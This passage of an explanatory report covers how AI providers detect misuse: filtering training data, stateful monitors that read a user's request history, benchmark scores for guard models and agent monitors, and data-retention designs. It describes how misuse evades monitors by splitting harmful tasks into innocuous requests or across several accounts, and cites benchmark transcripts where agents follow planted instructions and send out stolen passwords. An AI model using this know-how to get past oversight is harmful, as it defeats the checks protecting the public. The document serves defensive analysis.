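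The drawback of filtering is that the model also lacks the removed knowledge when a vaccine researcher needs it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model that can search a restricted database. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved users. They estimate that the developer could make the complete model fairly cheaply by training the filtered one on the missing material.

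### When a gap stays closed to the model

How long a filter keeps knowledge from a model depends partly on how often that knowledge appears in the training data. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the relevant documents, as the keyword screen did in testing, and its misses are independent. If a fact appears in five documents, the filter catches all of them about 90% of the time. If it appears in 1,000, about 20 documents get through. The filter also passes documents that only imply the fact, like those giving the distances to City 50337.

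A model can't infer some facts from the rest of its training data. If a filter removes last week's winning lottery numbers, the model can't work them out, even if it has read every other article about lotteries. Many laboratory details can be partly inferred, because theory narrows down the possible values, but only an experiment can settle which is right.

A model's chance of working out what is missing depends on how many steps that takes and how reliably it performs each one. A model that gets each step right 56% of the time, the rate at which GPT-3.5 named the hidden cities, would complete four steps in a row about 10% of the time. At 95% per step, it would complete all four about 81% of the time. Less than doubling the success rate on each step therefore makes success on the whole chain about eight times as likely. These figures assume that the steps are independent, which real steps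 seldom are, and a model that can check its work may do better still. A filter tested on one generation of models may therefore protect much less in the next.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very capable models might reverse the trend they found by learning from the few examples the filter misses or from search results. They argue that filtering would still be useful, because a model that has to work out a dangerous procedure must reason about it at length. That reasoning gives a gate on the live model much more text to examine than a short answer from memory would.

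## Monitoring across requests and accounts

A gate on a live model can also gather more evidence by keeping a record of a user's earlier requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a case in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, so a stateless gate would have no grounds for blocking a single cover letter. But if one account requests 40 cover letters in 40 different names, a record of the first 39 provides strong grounds for blocking the last.

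### From single requests to a verdict on a user

A stateful gate collects requests into groups, usually one per account. A busy user can write more in a month than a classifier can read at once, so the gate condenses each group and scores the result as a whole. If the score is high enough, the service can refuse the next request, send it to a fallback model, alert a reviewer or close the account.

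A hypothetical example shows how much monitoring across requests can help. A service has 10 million users, 100 of whom want to do something harmful that requires four pieces of information. One innocent user in 100 asks for any given piece, but only one in 10,000 asks for all four.

| Whom the gate flags | Harmful users flagged | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who asks for one particular piece | 100 | about 100,000 |
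| Anyone who asks for all four pieces | 100 | about 1,000 |

Grouping the requests raises the share of correct flags from about one in 1,000 to one in 11. The 1,000 innocent users still flagged are probably specialists who need all four pieces for their work. Tracking requests for longer would not distinguish them from the harmful users, because both groups make the same requests. The service needs outside information about them, which trusted access provides.

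Brown and colleagues condense a user's history to the prompts that a small classifier scored as most harmful, up to 30 of them, regardless of when the user sent them. Keeping only the latest requests would be simpler, but it could drop a worrying question from three weeks ago if the user has asked for 200 recipes since. With each new request, a language model reads the saved prompts and labels the user harmful or benign. The method takes one extra model call per request and little storage.

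Giving the classifier more text does not always help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites one study in which monitors often did better with less of the record. In another study it cites, monitors that were simply given more history missed a hidden task, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### How long to remember

The time window is the period for which the gate keeps earlier requests. A gate with a 30-day window cannot connect a question asked in March with one asked in June, even though a laboratory project can easily last that long. But a longer window gives innocent users more time to accumulate requests that look suspicious.

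Suppose a gate flags any account that sends four mildly suspicious requests within a set window, and a biology student sends one every 30 days on average, at random times. The student has about a 2% chance of being flagged with a 30-day window, but a 35% chance with a 90-day window. Bringing the 90-day figure back below 2% would require raising the threshold to eight requests, and the gate would then miss someone who needed only four answers. A long window is therefore useful only if the classifier can judge whether the requests fit together, rather than just count them.

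### How well stateful gates have done in tests

To test their method, Brown and colleagues simulated harmful and innocent users with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts each. The harmful users' prompts came from biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the innocent users' prompts came from a standard set of questions that the same models almost always answer. The results below are given as AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

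| Classifier | One prompt at a time | Saved prompts of one user |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard model trained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but improved much more when given the saved ones. As with the agents that shared tables of customer data, saved information helps most when the model can reason about it.

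An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for a large service. If the scores of harmful and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with that AUC catches about 21% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 6% at an AUC of 0.71. On the service with 10 million users, it would catch about 21 of the 100 harmful users and flag about 100,000 innocent users. Brown and colleagues also found that determined attackers could still raise the false-positive rate considerably.

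Guard models that haven't been trained for this purpose gain less from seeing several steps together. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, each with a harmful goal but individual steps that look legitimate. The best of four guard models flagged 4.11% of the tasks from the first step alone and 27.03% from all the steps together. The other three flagged 0.9% to 2.3% from the first step and 15% to 17% from all the steps. Those three are from the same family and did about equally well on the full tasks despite ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so Feng and colleagues suspect that their training data held them back rather than their size.

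Even 27% may overstate the best model's performance. All the tasks were harmful, so the test couldn't measure a false-positive rate, and any classifier has more chances to find something suspicious in a longer text. Some of the increase might also have occurred on harmless tasks.

The guard models receive only the instructions, but the agent's actions can provide a monitor with more evidence. In one agent framework, a judge model given the full record found harmful behaviour in 30% of runs after the first step and in 68% after the third. The judge's prompt stated the harmful goal, which gave it an advantage. Still, a record of which files an agent deleted is easier to assess than a request to tidy up some files.

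### Flagging in time

The October 2026 misuse benchmark also tests whether a monitor flags misuse at the right time. It defines a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and emails out stolen passwords at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to stop it from sending the passwords.

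The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. They cover harmful tasks that a user splits into innocuous requests, and attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in the data an agent reads. Its researchers compared 17 monitor set-ups. The ones they recommend, which judge the agent's actions, reached an AUC of 0.95 on the split-up tasks and 0.99 on the planted instructions. But a flag anywhere in the transcript counts toward AUC. When only flags inside the harm window counted, every monitor did poorly on the split-up tasks, even though the window for those tasks was typically ten messages long, compared with two for planted instructions.

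The benchmark allows monitors a false-positive rate of up to 10%. That is useful for comparing them, but a service running a million harmless agent tasks a day could have 100,000 false alarms. That might be tolerable if each flag only triggered a second automated check, but not if it closed an account.

How much a late flag matters depends on the harm. Once passwords are stolen, nobody can take them back. If a user needs four answers to make a weapon, a flag after the third lets the provider withhold the fourth. If the flag comes after the fourth, the provider may still have time to warn the authorities before the user finishes making the weapon.

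### One person, several accounts

All these per-user results assume that the provider knows which requests come from the same person. But logs record accounts, and the provider cannot prove from them that two accounts belong to different people.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved a general version of this limit for computer networks whose members know one another only through messages. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant can pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal everyone's resources are and how closely the participants coordinate. Requiring a resource for each identity, such as money or computing time, still lets a participant create as many identities as their resources allow.

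An AI company is in a better position than such a network, because it can act as the authority itself. But it can vouch for identities only as far as it has checked them, and an email address is weak evidence of who someone is. Firms that use a Chinese Wall avoid this problem because they know their own analysts.

Suppose the 100 harmful users in the four-piece example split their requests across accounts that the service cannot link. The rule that flags anyone who asks for all four pieces catches none of them, but still flags the 1,000 specialists, who have no reason to use more than one account. Sun and colleagues prove in general that a provider unable to link accounts can lower an attacker's chances only by refusing more innocent requests.

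One account can also carry requests from several people. Anthropic reports that a criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In a log sorted by key, the criminal's requests would appear under the key's owner. A developer that builds an app on another company's model may also send all its users' requests through one account. The developer can often tell those users apart when the model's provider cannot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that monitoring end users may also be relevant for these developers.

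A provider can instead group requests by content, which does not depend on accounts. Anthropic's Clio system sorts millions of conversation snippets into clusters to reveal coordinated abuse, though Brown and colleagues note that it has no published detection rates. Grouping by content also brings together strangers with the same innocent interest, so thirty students with the same chemistry homework could look like a coordinated campaign.

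Brown and colleagues argue that monitoring accounts is still worthwhile because opening new ones takes money and effort, and the pattern of accounts may itself look unusual. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 partly by finding and banning the accounts involved. This case shows that the method can work against a capable opponent, but it doesn't show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

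### Who keeps the record

Requests can be judged together only if someone keeps them. Many businesses have agreed with their AI provider on zero data retention, under which the provider checks each request and then discards it. A gate that works this way is almost by definition stateless, meaning it judges each request without reference to earlier ones. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so it can count how often it has flagged a customer, but those results don't help it detect a harmful combination whose parts all pass without a flag.

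With the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

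These protections are fairly strict, but the amount of stored text is large. If 10,000 employees at a company each sent 20 prompts per working day, a 30-day log would hold more than four million prompts. Some would contain legal advice, medical details or unannounced deals. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential.

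OpenAI responded in August with a different design. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer, who can share the text to support an appeal.

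*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, which Anthropic announced in September. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read it | Who acts on a flag |
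|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Automated systems, and approved Anthropic reviewers in cases such as a flag | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Anthropic's automated systems and the customer's staff | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems and the customer's staff | The customer investigates, and OpenAI can enforce its rules |
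| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI, encrypted | OpenAI's automated systems, and its staff only if the law requires it | The customer investigates, and OpenAI can enforce its rules |

OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation described both forms of the system and referred customers to an appendix of the white paper. Anthropic planned a phased rollout in the autumn. Until its system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic has therefore accepted a temporary gap in the monitoring it had called essential. The risk from a large bank's own employees is probably small, but Anthropic warns that criminals steal such customers' credentials and that this is hard to detect without a record of normal traffic.

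OpenAI also keeps logs of ordinary business traffic for up to 30 days by default, so the two companies differed mainly over customers who had negotiated an exemption. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude a model from particular customers' zero-retention arrangements if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store flagged material and have people read it, after notifying the customer in writing.

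### What the new arrangements cost

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. The same applies to Anthropic's system, where, according to Help Net Security, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has a security team cleared to read confidential material, but a company of ten people may have nobody to read its alerts.

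Sending flags to the customer works well when an employee or a thief is misusing the customer's account, but badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. For example, alerting the operator of the biology platform whose accounts Anthropic banned would have achieved nothing, except perhaps to warn the operator. Anthropic can reduce this danger by offering the system only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI's design handles this case somewhat better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it.

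A category and a severity level are weak evidence for cutting off a customer. If the alert is false, OpenAI cannot find out by reading the conversation, and an innocent hospital or law firm may be unable to share the text in its defence. Anthropic acknowledges that human review still helps confirm real misuse and clear up false positives. When customers control the storage, that benefit depends on their having the staff and the honesty to do the review.

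Storing each customer's records separately could also limit which requests the gate can connect. If the automated systems examine each customer's records separately, they cannot link a question from one company with a question from another, though a provider that held all the records in one place could do so.

Customers also have to trust the software that reads their records. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes techniques such as remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what program is running on a distant computer. This gives stronger assurance than a written promise, but Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. For example, a customer who has verified that a program reports only severe misuse has to check it again after every update.

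A provider can also reduce the loss of privacy by storing less. Brown and colleagues' method keeps at most 30 prompts per user instead of a full log. But these are the prompts that look worst on their own, so leaking them could embarrass an innocent toxicologist more than leaking the whole history, which would show the context.

None of this helps people with personal accounts. OpenAI designed its system for businesses and developers, and its consumer settings are unchanged. Anthropic already kept consumer conversations before June. Individuals, who are the least able to negotiate, therefore have fewer ways to limit who can read their prompts.

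### Identity checks and shared warnings

The most direct remedy for the linkage problem is to check who opens each account. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and note that banks already have to verify their customers, which could help an AI company identify who is behind an account. Such checks would make it more expensive to hold many accounts, but they would not stop two people from dividing the requests between them. People working together can defeat a query auditor in the same way if it keeps a separate history for each user.

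Identity checks would burden many people who mean no harm. Someone asking about an abusive partner, an illness or an employer's fraud may have good reason to stay anonymous, and some honest users have no bank account or valid passport. The checks would also attach names to stored conversations, so a leak or a lawsuit would do more damage.

A provider can reduce this burden by checking fewer people. In the earlier example, requiring a verified identity only for one necessary piece would affect about 100,000 innocent users instead of 10 million. This resembles the policy of always blocking the rarest piece, with an identity check in place of a refusal. The provider also does not need names to link accounts. A bank or another trusted organization could in principle confirm that two accounts have the same owner without revealing who the owner is.

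Even with better checks, a company cannot see what its users ask other companies' models, such as the prompts that the biology platform sent to more permissive models. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which can alert others to a campaign once someone has found it. To detect a harmful combination of requests split between companies, the companies would have to compare requests from users whom none of them yet suspects, and each would learn a lot about its competitors' customers.

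Sharing lists of banned users would reveal less, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one user in 1,000, independently. Someone who uses all five has about a 0.5% chance of losing at least one account, and can usually keep using the other four. If the companies copied each other's bans, that would become a 0.5% chance of losing all five. If they instead shared a description of the suspicious behaviour, each company could check its own records before acting, and the user would have more than one chance of a fair decision.

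Cooperation among providers also cannot cover models that people download and run themselves, because no company receives those requests.
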